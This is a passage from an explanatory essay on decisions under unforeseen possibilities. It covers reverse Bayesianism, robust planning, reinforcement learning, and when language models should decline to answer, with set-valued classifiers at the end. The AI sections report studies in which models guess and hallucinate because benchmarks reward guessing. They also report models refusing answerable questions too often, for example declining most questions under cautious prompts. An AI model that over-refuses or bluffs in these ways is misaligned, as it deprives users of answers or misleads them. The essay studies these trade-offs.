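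Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't say where an agent's original probabilities come from. That is fair, but a Bayesian needs to supply the missing judgement only once, while their agent must supply another after every discovery. The rule also can't help her before the discovery, when she is deciding whether to use the treatment at all.

Becoming aware of a new possibility may also require changing the relative probabilities of the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, which had not occurred to him. An affair should now seem less likely relative to their simply being good friends,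 even though he had already considered both explanations.

Splitting old possibilities more finely can have the same effect. In another of their examples, someone wonders whether the foreign film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. Suppose she at first thought the two genres equally likely. Knowing the cinema owner's simple tastes, she now thinks there is an 80% chance that the language will be easy, and she expects three quarters of easy films but only a quarter of difficult ones to be thrillers. Her probability of a thriller therefore rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%.

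A defender can split such cases into two stages, in which the agent first adds the new possibility while keeping her ratios, and then learns from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the stages to prompt the second change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates growing awareness into two stages, but in his version the agent first revises what she is aware of and only then extends her beliefs to cover it. He argues that nobody can properly state a rule like reverse Bayesianism without an account of the first stage.

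The rule seems reasonable when the new possibility excludes the old ones and provides no evidence about them. The doctor should keep her ratio if she reads about liver damage in a chemistry journal. If she learns of it because the pilot study kept careless records, she should also doubt the 60% and the 40%. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the agent had thought possible.

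### Robust decision making

Planners often have to commit to something before any discovery arrives. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a method for testing plans when nobody can agree on probabilities. It works roughly as follows:

1. The planners agree on their goals, their options, the factors they are unsure about, and a computer model that connects them.
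2. They run each plan through a large number of possible futures, without saying how likely any of them is.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by choosing a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and test it again.
5. They compare the surviving plans and ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify choosing a different one.

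In 2010, Lempert and David Groves reported applying the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in an area east of Los Angeles. The agency's existing plan became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain reached the groundwater, all at the same time. Letting the agency revise the plan as conditions changed eliminated many of the high-cost outcomes. A more ambitious version brought forward groundwater storage and water recycling, then added efficiency measures and storm-water capture if shortages seemed to be coming.

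The improvement was in simulated futures, and nobody had said how likely those futures were, so it doesn't show how much the agency's risk fell. The simulations also varied only the factors that the planners had put into the model, so they could reveal an overlooked combination of droughts and import cuts but not an overlooked factor. The resulting plan probably helps more with unawareness, because the agency watches the balance between supply and demand, where a shortage shows up whether or not anyone foresaw its cause.

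### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning mostly ignores this problem. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard theory assumes an environment that behaves the same way after training as it did during training. The program then learns to maximise the expected value of

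G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number below 1.

Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, such as varying the training environment at random or training a program on many tasks so that it learns to adapt. But Lehman and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide what varies and which tasks to include, so training still depends on a list of possibilities, now drawn up by the researcher. They add that optimising hard for the listed situations may make a program worse at handling others, because it learns to rely on assumptions that hold only in training.

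Some of their other complaints are about discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the program would accept a loss of 10,000 then for a gain of 1 now. This is a serious fault in a program that will run for years, but the program would have it even if it foresaw the loss perfectly.

They contrast this with evolution, which works without a list of outcomes or any forecasts. Organisms vary, and each lineage is in effect a bet on a way of surviving. New species create unforeseen problems for existing ones, and lineages whose bets fail die out. European zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and flourished there, although they had not evolved for those waters.

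We see only the lineages that survived, and they may just have been lucky. Suppose 1,024 lineages face ten disasters, each of which kills half of those left at random. One lineage will survive all ten, but it has no better chance than any other of surviving an eleventh. Selection can favor hardier lineages if the differences between them last. If half the lineages have a 90% chance of surviving each disaster and the other half have a 50% chance, about 99.7% of the survivors after ten disasters should be of the hardier kind. This helps with the next disaster only if the same trait still protects them. Even a long record of survival doesn't guarantee that, since trilobites died out after more than 200 million years.

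Evolution's robustness also depends on extinctions. A company can copy the method by testing many designs and dropping the ones that fail, provided that the failures do little damage. The method is much less attractive when failures harm patients, or when there is only one climate to experiment on.

### Whether broad training already covers novelty

Lehman and colleagues see no reason to expect a program to behave sensibly far from its training data. Suppose a foraging program meets an unknown mushroom that falls between several edible kinds. It might conclude that this one is edible too, when the wise choice is to leave it alone. A defender of current methods can reply that a program trained on enough varied data will rarely meet anything truly new, and Lehman and colleagues concede that large language models cope with a remarkable range of situations.

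They cite the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet designed to need skills that models could not have learned from their training data. Language models had found these puzzles very hard until recently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on the original puzzles, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

So models can become able to solve a kind of problem they once failed at. That is only weak evidence that broad training prepares a model for surprises, because Chollet described the puzzles in 2019 and developers had years to work on them. A better test of unawareness would use a kind of problem that nobody had in mind when the model was trained. Even if a model failed that test, the failure would be little evidence of how often such problems come up in ordinary use.

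A more theoretical reply is that an agent could start with a prior so broad that it leaves nothing out. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving some weight to every pattern that a computer program could generate, with shorter programs getting more. If the world follows a program K bits long, the expected total of the agent's squared prediction errors, over all time, is at most

(K × ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K.

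This prior includes every computable world, so in principle it removes unawareness about what the agent will observe. But no computer can calculate it, and any practical approximation leaves some programs out. The guarantee also allows many mistakes. For a program of 1,000 bits, the bound on total error is about 347, where a confident but wrong prediction counts as 1. Like the Hedge algorithm's bound, this offers little protection if one mistake could be ruinous. The prior also covers only what she will observe, so she still needs a way to judge how good or bad an unfamiliar outcome is.

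### What still helps

Some forms of abstaining and hedging don't require a complete list of possible outcomes, because they limit the damage from an event whatever its cause. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) catalogues more than 110 strategies that people use in at least two fields. Gutfraind began collecting them after noticing that experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering relied on the same ones, such as several layers of defence and systems that can recover from damage. The catalogue shows how widespread these strategies are, but not how well they work.

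Preferring reversible actions is probably the easiest rule to justify. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can expect to become aware of more possibilities even if she can't say what they will be. If so, she has a reason to prefer actions she can undo, much as she has a reason to wait for the answer to a question she can already state. Even supporters of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight admit that scientists can't yet predict all the effects of doing so worldwide, which counts in favour of starting with a small deployment that can be stopped.

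Keeping the status quo can have irreversible effects. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, coal was Europe's usual fuel, and the decision-makers did not consider coal's effect on the climate. A country that stayed with coal because it was familiar would have chosen the option with the larger unlisted harm.

Reserves work similarly. A plane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination does slightly better on a normal day, but Lehman and colleagues note that spare fuel helps in many emergencies, including ones that nobody has described. Savings, spare hospital beds and stored water also have many uses.

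Diversity protects against everything failing at once, but it also makes it more likely that something will fail. Lehman and colleagues warn that identical copies of one program, running in hundreds of cars, may all fail in the same rare weather. Suppose each of ten suppliers has an independent 5% chance of a hidden defect. A clinic that uses one supplier has a 5% chance of losing its whole supply. If it uses all ten, it has a 40% chance of at least one defect but almost no chance that all ten are defective. As with any hedge, the protection disappears if the suppliers fail together, for instance because they all buy the same contaminated ingredient.

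None of these policies is optimal in the decision-theoretic sense, because an optimal option is the best one on a list, judged over a set of states, and here both the list and the set may be incomplete. Each policy could also do worse than its opposite in some unlisted state. For example, spare fuel could feed a fire, a reversible promise could fail to deter an enemy, and a tenth supplier could be the one that poisons a patient. The case for these policies rests on what has helped with past surprises, and on a judgement that the future will resemble the past enough for the same policies to help again.

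It is hard to say how far to take precautions against outcomes that nobody has listed. An airline can calculate what an extra tonne of fuel costs on every flight, but it can estimate the benefit only for the emergencies it has thought of.

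## When a language model should decline to answer

A language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, may answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly or say "I don't know". Long before such programs existed, engineers worked out a rule for when a machine should decline to answer. The rule requires the probability that the answer is right, and for some questions nobody can supply it.

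### Setting a price on errors

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow considered machines that read printed characters and can hand a doubtful one to a person. Suppose a misread character costs 10 and a clerk's time costs 1. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, guessing has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), so the machine should guess only if p is above 90%. In general, it should decline when p is below

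1 − (cost of declining)/(cost of an error).

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these persist partly because most tests of language models don't penalize errors. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then never scores less than "I don't know" and may score more, so guessing makes sense even when the chance of being right is unknown.

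One review of ten widely used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

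| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini comes out ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

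p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is above t. This is Chow's rule in reverse, since the examiner picks the threshold first and then sets the penalty that makes it optimal. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 75%, which does not fit its own formula.)

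With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both do worse than a model that declines every question, which scores 0. o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini only if the threshold is below about 4%.

Some school exams have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used them in specialized hallucination tests, but usually without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model will be best for every penalty. They also want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialized ones, which developers can ignore. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies too much between users for a benchmark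 to capture.

### When confidence is only a range

The threshold rule compares p with t, so it can't determine whether to answer when the evidence allows values of p on both sides of t. Suppose the chance p that a model's answer is right is between 60% and 95%, and nobody can narrow that range or say which parts of it are more likely. With a threshold t of 75%, the expected score for answering is 4p − 3, which ranges from −0.6 to 0.8. The table shows the results for this and other thresholds.

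| Threshold | Penalty | Score if p is 60% | Score if p is 95% | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Answer | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Answer | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | Decline | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −3 | 0.5 | Decline | Decline |

At 75%, the worst-case rule recommends declining because 0 is better than −0.6. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest missed opportunity, recommends answering because the regret from answering is at most 0.6, while the regret from declining could be 0.8. Hurwicz's rule switches from declining to answering when the weight on the best case exceeds 3/7, the same point as in the clinic's choice between two treatments, because the ratio of possible loss to possible gain is the same. Maximality permits either reply. Bewley's rule would keep the status quo, but it is unclear whether a model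 that has just received a question has one.

Under the table's maxmin expected utility rule, the model answers only if the lowest value of p is above the threshold. Minimax regret requires only the midpoint of the range, here 77.5%, to be above it. Using the midpoint looks reasonable for a narrow range but odd for a very wide one. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the midpoint would be 50%, and the model would answer whenever the penalty is below 1. That treats complete ignorance as an even chance of being right, which is hard to defend.

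The stricter test suits a developer who has promised a minimum standard, as an engineer does when certifying a bridge. But under it, a model with a wide range for every question would hardly ever answer.

### Whether confidence affects declining

Before producing each word, a language model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. These probabilities describe what text is likely to follow, and they may not match the chance that an answer is true.

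Researchers therefore check the probabilities a model gives its answers against its track record, as Knight thought one could do for a person's judgements. For example, they collect many answers to which the model gave about 80%, count how many were right, and correct the probabilities if the share is far from 80%. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text, but less so after later training with rewards.

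Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects when it declines to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) first had to answer all of them and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each chosen option and calibrated these probabilities on another 1,000 questions.

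They then added a fifth option, declining, and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct answer. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline much better than the question's difficulty, topic or wording did. The model declined gradually less often as its confidence rose, and was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

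So declining depends on confidence, but GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. On the calibration questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time, so a fixed confidence cut-off should have separated right from wrong answers fairly sharply. But GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, and the share of right answers among those it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

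To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They did the following:

1. They recorded the model's activity on 25 questions it answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence, all correctly.
2. They subtracted the average activity of the second group from that of the first.
3. They added the difference to the model's activity on new questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

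At the strongest settings tested, lowering the model's confidence made it decline 66.5% of the questions, and raising it cut this to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls declining, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to decline, so the difference they added may partly represent a preference for answering.

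The wording of the instructions also matters a lot. In the last part of the study, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of questions when it was free to answer or decline, and they left it out of the analysis.

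### Filters that decide which answers to show

Since models respond unreliably to a stated threshold, t, a developer could leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to decline. It scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and declining 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t, so the best choices are the same under both.

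The simplest filter asks the model whether its own answer is true, converts the result into a probability using 500 calibration questions, and shows the answer only if that probability is above t. A second method uses a separate selector trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs marked right or wrong. A third trains the model itself by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and the test questions were new ones from TriviaQA and a second collection, NQ-Open. The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%.

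| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
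| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Decline every question | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the calibrated filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Stating the threshold alone did much worse than declining every question. The results for reinforcement learning varied too much between training runs to show whether any version helped. One difficulty is that this kind of training compares several replies to the same question. If none of the replies declines to answer, right answers score 1 point more than wrong ones whatever the threshold, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that comparison.

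On NQ-Open, every method scored below a model that always declines, partly because the automatic marking required an exact match with a listed answer. A human reviewer, using suggestions from ChatGPT, checked 150 replies from both collections and found 40 right answers that the marking had rejected. After partial corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to 0 to tell whether it was positive or negative.

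The poor result on NQ-Open shows Knight's difficulty with comparison classes in practice. A developer can measure how often the answers a selector lets through are right, but only on questions somebody has already marked. At a threshold of 65%, those answers were right 84% of the time on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. A developer who wants to use the selector on a third kind of question may have no reason to think it resembles one collection more than the other. If the developer treats the two figures as the ends of a range, the midpoint is 69%. Minimax regret then recommends showing the answers, and maxmin expected utility recommends withholding them. Even this range may be too optimistic, since accuracy on the third kind could be lower than on either collection.

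### Three reasons for not knowing

All these questions had known answers. In other cases, the best response depends on why the model lacks an answer, so "I don't know" may be the wrong reply even when the model shouldn't guess.

A model may lack a fact that exists, such as someone's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only by having seen it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after the first stage of training. This is because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. A system could still avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and declining everything else.

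When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under the threshold rule, the model should have declined, because a blind guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, far below any sensible threshold. The missing fact may be easy to look up, so searching for it is often better than declining.

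**The question is underspecified.** Suppose a question has two equally likely readings and the model can answer both correctly. Picking one gives a 50% chance of being right, for an expected score of −1 at a 75% threshold. Declining scores 0. Asking the user which one they meant and then answering is worth 1 minus the trouble of the extra exchange, so asking is better than declining unless that trouble outweighs the value of a right answer. Kalai and colleagues' scheme scores each reply separately and gives no credit for asking.

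A model first has to recognise why it is uncertain. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 650 cases in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*. In some cases a document was missing, in others the user's request was ambiguous, and in others the model needed to reason more carefully about information it already had. In the first and third kinds of case, an answer existed but the model lacked it. The model could search for documents, ask the user or reason step by step, and the researchers recorded how often it chose correctly.

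The six models tested chose correctly between 41% and 55% of the time. This is poor, because always asking the user would have been right in 38% of cases. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous requests but only 19% of the missing documents. In one example, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the model has a document about classes in London. The model may ask whether the user means London, when it should look for a better document. All six models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can ask too often as well as too rarely.

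Liu and colleagues set aside questions such as what the weather will be in 2050, for which they think a model should always say that it doesn't know. That seems right if the user wants to know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon. But a model can answer some questions about the future well without being certain. Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, but a model that answers "50%" has given the user all the information there is. Declining makes most sense when even a probability would have no basis, and even then a model may be able to give a useful range.

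The threshold rule is hard to apply to this last group. A developer can measure how often a model is right about birthdays by checking its answers, but can't do the same for questions like Keynes's about the prospect of a war.

### Questions that have no answer

Without a probability for each question, a model could still learn to recognise those it should not answer directly. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of such questions, including ones with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. None of the 20 models they tested declined reliably, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined about 24% less often when they should have.

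In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten open models to find out why they answer or abstain. They tested the models on answerable questions, one set of questions with no definite answer, and two sets in which the supplied text lacked the necessary information. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The stronger tendency matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

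The balance between answering and declining usually leaned further towards declining when a question was unanswerable, so the models had information about which questions they could answer. But the balance still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers traced the choice between answering and declining to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that promote answering mostly act early in the calculation, while those that promote declining mostly act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier effect.

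Strengthening the late components reduced attempts to answer unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to about 42%. Strengthening the early components had the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small network to decide whether to answer, using the activity of these components. It chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models alone, and refusals of answerable questions fell from 32% to 13%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components did no better than the models alone.

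So some of the trade-off between answering too much and declining too much comes from the model's poor use of information it already has. The gain fell to about 7 percentage points on two collections that the network had not trained on. The main tests covered only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), much smaller than the leading ones. The study concerned only questions with no answer, so it doesn't show that the same network would detect a wrong birthday.

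### Whether longer reasoning hurts

Developers often let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which helps with mathematics. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) predicts that long reasoning makes answers worse when nobody can know the answer. In Bogdan's theory, each step of reasoning provides some information but also commits the reasoner more firmly to a view of how reliable its evidence is. The theory treats this commitment as a drawback, so a reasoner who is very unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few steps.

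Bogdan tested the prediction on items that included forecasts of one-off events, invented facts, moral dilemmas and encounters with opponents of an unknown type. In one example, a hospital has one ventilator for two patients with the same clinical profile, and the model must propose a fair way to decide who gets it. Seven models answered each of the 45 items five times at each of five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited, giving 7,875 responses.

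Bogdan reports that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the Knightian items by 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such loss on matched items with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, in the same direction but inconclusive in the two leading commercial systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

This supports the prediction as Bogdan stated it, and he registered the test before collecting the data. An early version of the plan required an effect of 10 points, while the final one required more than 6. The estimate is above both thresholds, but the lower end of the interval is above only the 6-point threshold.

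A harder problem is defining "accuracy" here. Bogdan chose Knightian items, which have no correct probability to check an answer against, and the design called for experts to judge how coherent the replies were. A muddled answer about the ventilator is worse than a clear one, but it isn't false in the way a wrong birthday is. The drop might occur because long reasoning leads a model to an unjustified answer, which would be a reason to decline sooner. It might also come from replies that shift between several positions without settling on any, which would only be a reason to keep the reasoning short.

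The theory also covers less than the word "Knightian" suggests, as Bogdan acknowledges. It gives the reasoner a probability distribution over how reliable its evidence is, and that distribution is as hard to justify as the weights in the smooth model.

### What declining costs

A model that declines every question never makes an error, so a low error rate alone proves little. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong when it had to answer all 1,000. When it could decline, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. It therefore gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones.

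That exchange is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of about 60%. Above a threshold of 69%, the answers GPT-4o still gave were not accurate enough, and declining all 1,000 questions would have scored better. Its choices about when to decline therefore scored better than both answering everything and declining everything only between those two thresholds.

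These calculations give declining a score of 0, but its value depends on what the user does next. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a right answer scores 1 while a wrong one scores −3. If she has no one else to ask and will act on her own guess, which is right half the time, declining gives her an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Answering would then help her whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%. If she could instead walk to a pharmacist who is sure to know, and the inconvenience subtracts 0.2, declining is worth 0.8 and the model should answer only if its chance is above 95%.

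The same question can therefore call for very different thresholds, even when the model has a precise probability for its answer. A single threshold will make the model too cautious for the first user or not cautious enough for the second, and the developer usually can't tell which of them is asking.

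## Answers that give a set or a range

A program that can't justify a single answer can name several possible answers, or give a range for a probability, instead of declining. The user then makes the final choice. A doctor would probably rather hear "flu or pneumonia" than nothing. But a list of every possible answer would always include the right one, so researchers need a way to decide which answers to include and whether the result is useful.

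### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, can make almost any classifier return sets. Suppose a program looks at photographs of diseased leaves and gives probabilities to rust, blight and mildew. Nobody knows how accurate these probabilities are. To get sets that contain the right disease 80% of the time, a developer does the following:

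1. She collects past photographs that the program did not train on and whose diseases an expert has identified.
2. She scores each photograph by subtracting the probability the program gave to the true disease from 1. A high score means the program did badly.
3. She sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, the program returns every disease whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

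Suppose nine past photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. The cut-off is the eighth score, 0.65, so the program returns every disease it gives a probability of at least 35%. If it gives rust 50%, blight 38% and mildew 12%, it returns "rust or blight". If it gives rust 90%, it returns only "rust". If it gives the three diseases 34%, 33% and 33%, it returns nothing. The developer can have it return all three in that case without weakening the guarantee.

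The guarantee comes from symmetry, like the probabilities of Knight's die. If the new photograph is no different in kind from the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is below the cut-off and the set contains the true disease. (Ties can only raise this figure.) The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate, but a bad program will produce higher scores and so return larger sets.

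The 80% is an average over all photographs. If a tenth of them show potato leaves, the program could miss the right disease in every one of those and still reach 80% by being right about 89% of the time on the rest. The figure is also an average over possible collections of past photographs. With a collection of nine photographs, the true rate for a particular cut-off will typically be about 12 percentage points away from 80%, compared with about 1 point for a collection of 999.

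A more serious problem is that new cases may differ from past ones. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a drone that photographs plants on different farms, sometimes in severe weather. If the nine past photographs were taken on clear days, and bad weather would have raised every score by 0.3, only five of the nine scores would have been at or below 0.65 in bad weather. The sets would then contain the right disease a little over half the time in such weather, and the farmer would get no warning.

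If the developer knows how the weather has changed, she can give more weight to past photographs taken in similar conditions. If she doesn't, she can use Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès's 2021 method, which loosens the cut-off after each miss and tightens it after each success. With a target of 80%, a miss moves the cut-off four times as far as a success. These movements balance only when successes are four times as common as misses, so the long-run success rate approaches 80% however conditions change. But someone has to identify the true disease each time, and as with the Hedge algorithm, the guarantee covers only the long run.

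### Credal classifiers

A credal classifier builds its answer from a credal set. One common way to build this set is to train several models and include their probability distributions and every weighted average of them. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the lowest and highest probabilities for any label always come from the models themselves, so the averages don't need to be checked. Here are invented probabilities from three models for one leaf.

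| | Rust | Blight | Mildew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 45% | 35% | 20% |

If a right label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected value of naming a disease is its probability. The classifier applies maximality, which means it drops a disease if some other disease is more probable in every model. Rust is more probable than mildew in all three models, so the classifier drops mildew. Whether rust is more probable than blight depends on the model, so the classifier keeps both and answers "rust or blight".

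The answer depends on which models the developer includes, since one unusual model that favours mildew would put it back on the list. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) borrows a test from conformal prediction, judging a credal set by whether it contains the true distribution and by how small it is. This standard is sensible but hard to check, because a developer usually sees one disease per leaf and never the true distribution.

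Tran and colleagues instead combine the models into a single distribution and then choose the set with the highest expected score. They create the models by repeatedly altering one trained network, so they don't have to train and store many. The best set always consists of the most probable labels, so the program only has to calculate how many to include.

The two methods respond to different kinds of uncertainty. If every model gives rust 51% and blight 49%, a credal classifier returns only "rust", because rust is more likely under every model. A program that scores sets under a single distribution may return both, because the leaf is nearly as likely to have blight.

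### How much a correct pair is worth

To compare classifiers that return sets, researchers often use discounted accuracy. An answer that leaves out the true label scores 0, and a correct set of k labels scores

(θ + (1 − θ)/k)/k,

where θ is a number that rewards caution. A correct single label always scores 1. With θ = 1, a correct pair scores 0.5, while θ = 1.6 raises this to 0.65 and θ = 2.2 raises it to 0.80. Tran and colleagues trace this family of scores to work by Marco Zaffalon and colleagues in 2012.

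The score of 0.5 is the natural starting point because a user who picks one of the two labels at random will be right half the time. With that score, a program with a single distribution never gains by returning a pair, since the average of two probabilities can't be higher than the larger one. A higher score makes sense if the user can do better than guess, or especially dislikes unexpected errors.

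The credit given for a correct set can decide which of two classifiers looks better. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. One classifier always names a single label and is right 80% of the time. A more cautious one gives a correct single label 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time, and is wrong the other 15%.

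| Credit for a correct pair | Single-label classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The cautious classifier gives up 15 correct single labels per 100 cases to avoid 5 errors, so it is worth using only if a correct pair earns a credit of more than 0.75. Lopes de Souza and colleagues observe that developers have had no practical way to choose this credit, and suggest finding it by asking the user. If she prefers the cautious classifier here, her credit is above 0.75, and the next question can use an example where the two classifiers would be equally good at a credit of 0.875. Each answer halves the range, so five answers would narrow it from 0.5–1 to a width of about 0.016.

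This assumes that only the number of labels matters to her. Lopes de Souza and colleagues doubt that this is always true. Someone looking at a picture of a car may prefer a list of three vehicles to a shorter list of a car and an animal. She may also prefer a wrong pair to a wrong single label, even though both score 0, because she could at least tell from the pair that the program was unsure.

### Why it is hard to reward an honest range

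A range of probabilities is harder to score than a set of labels. For a single probability, forecasters can use the Brier score, a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, where q is the forecast chance of rain. A forecaster who thinks the chance is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. A score is called strictly proper when, as here, the honest forecast is the only best one.

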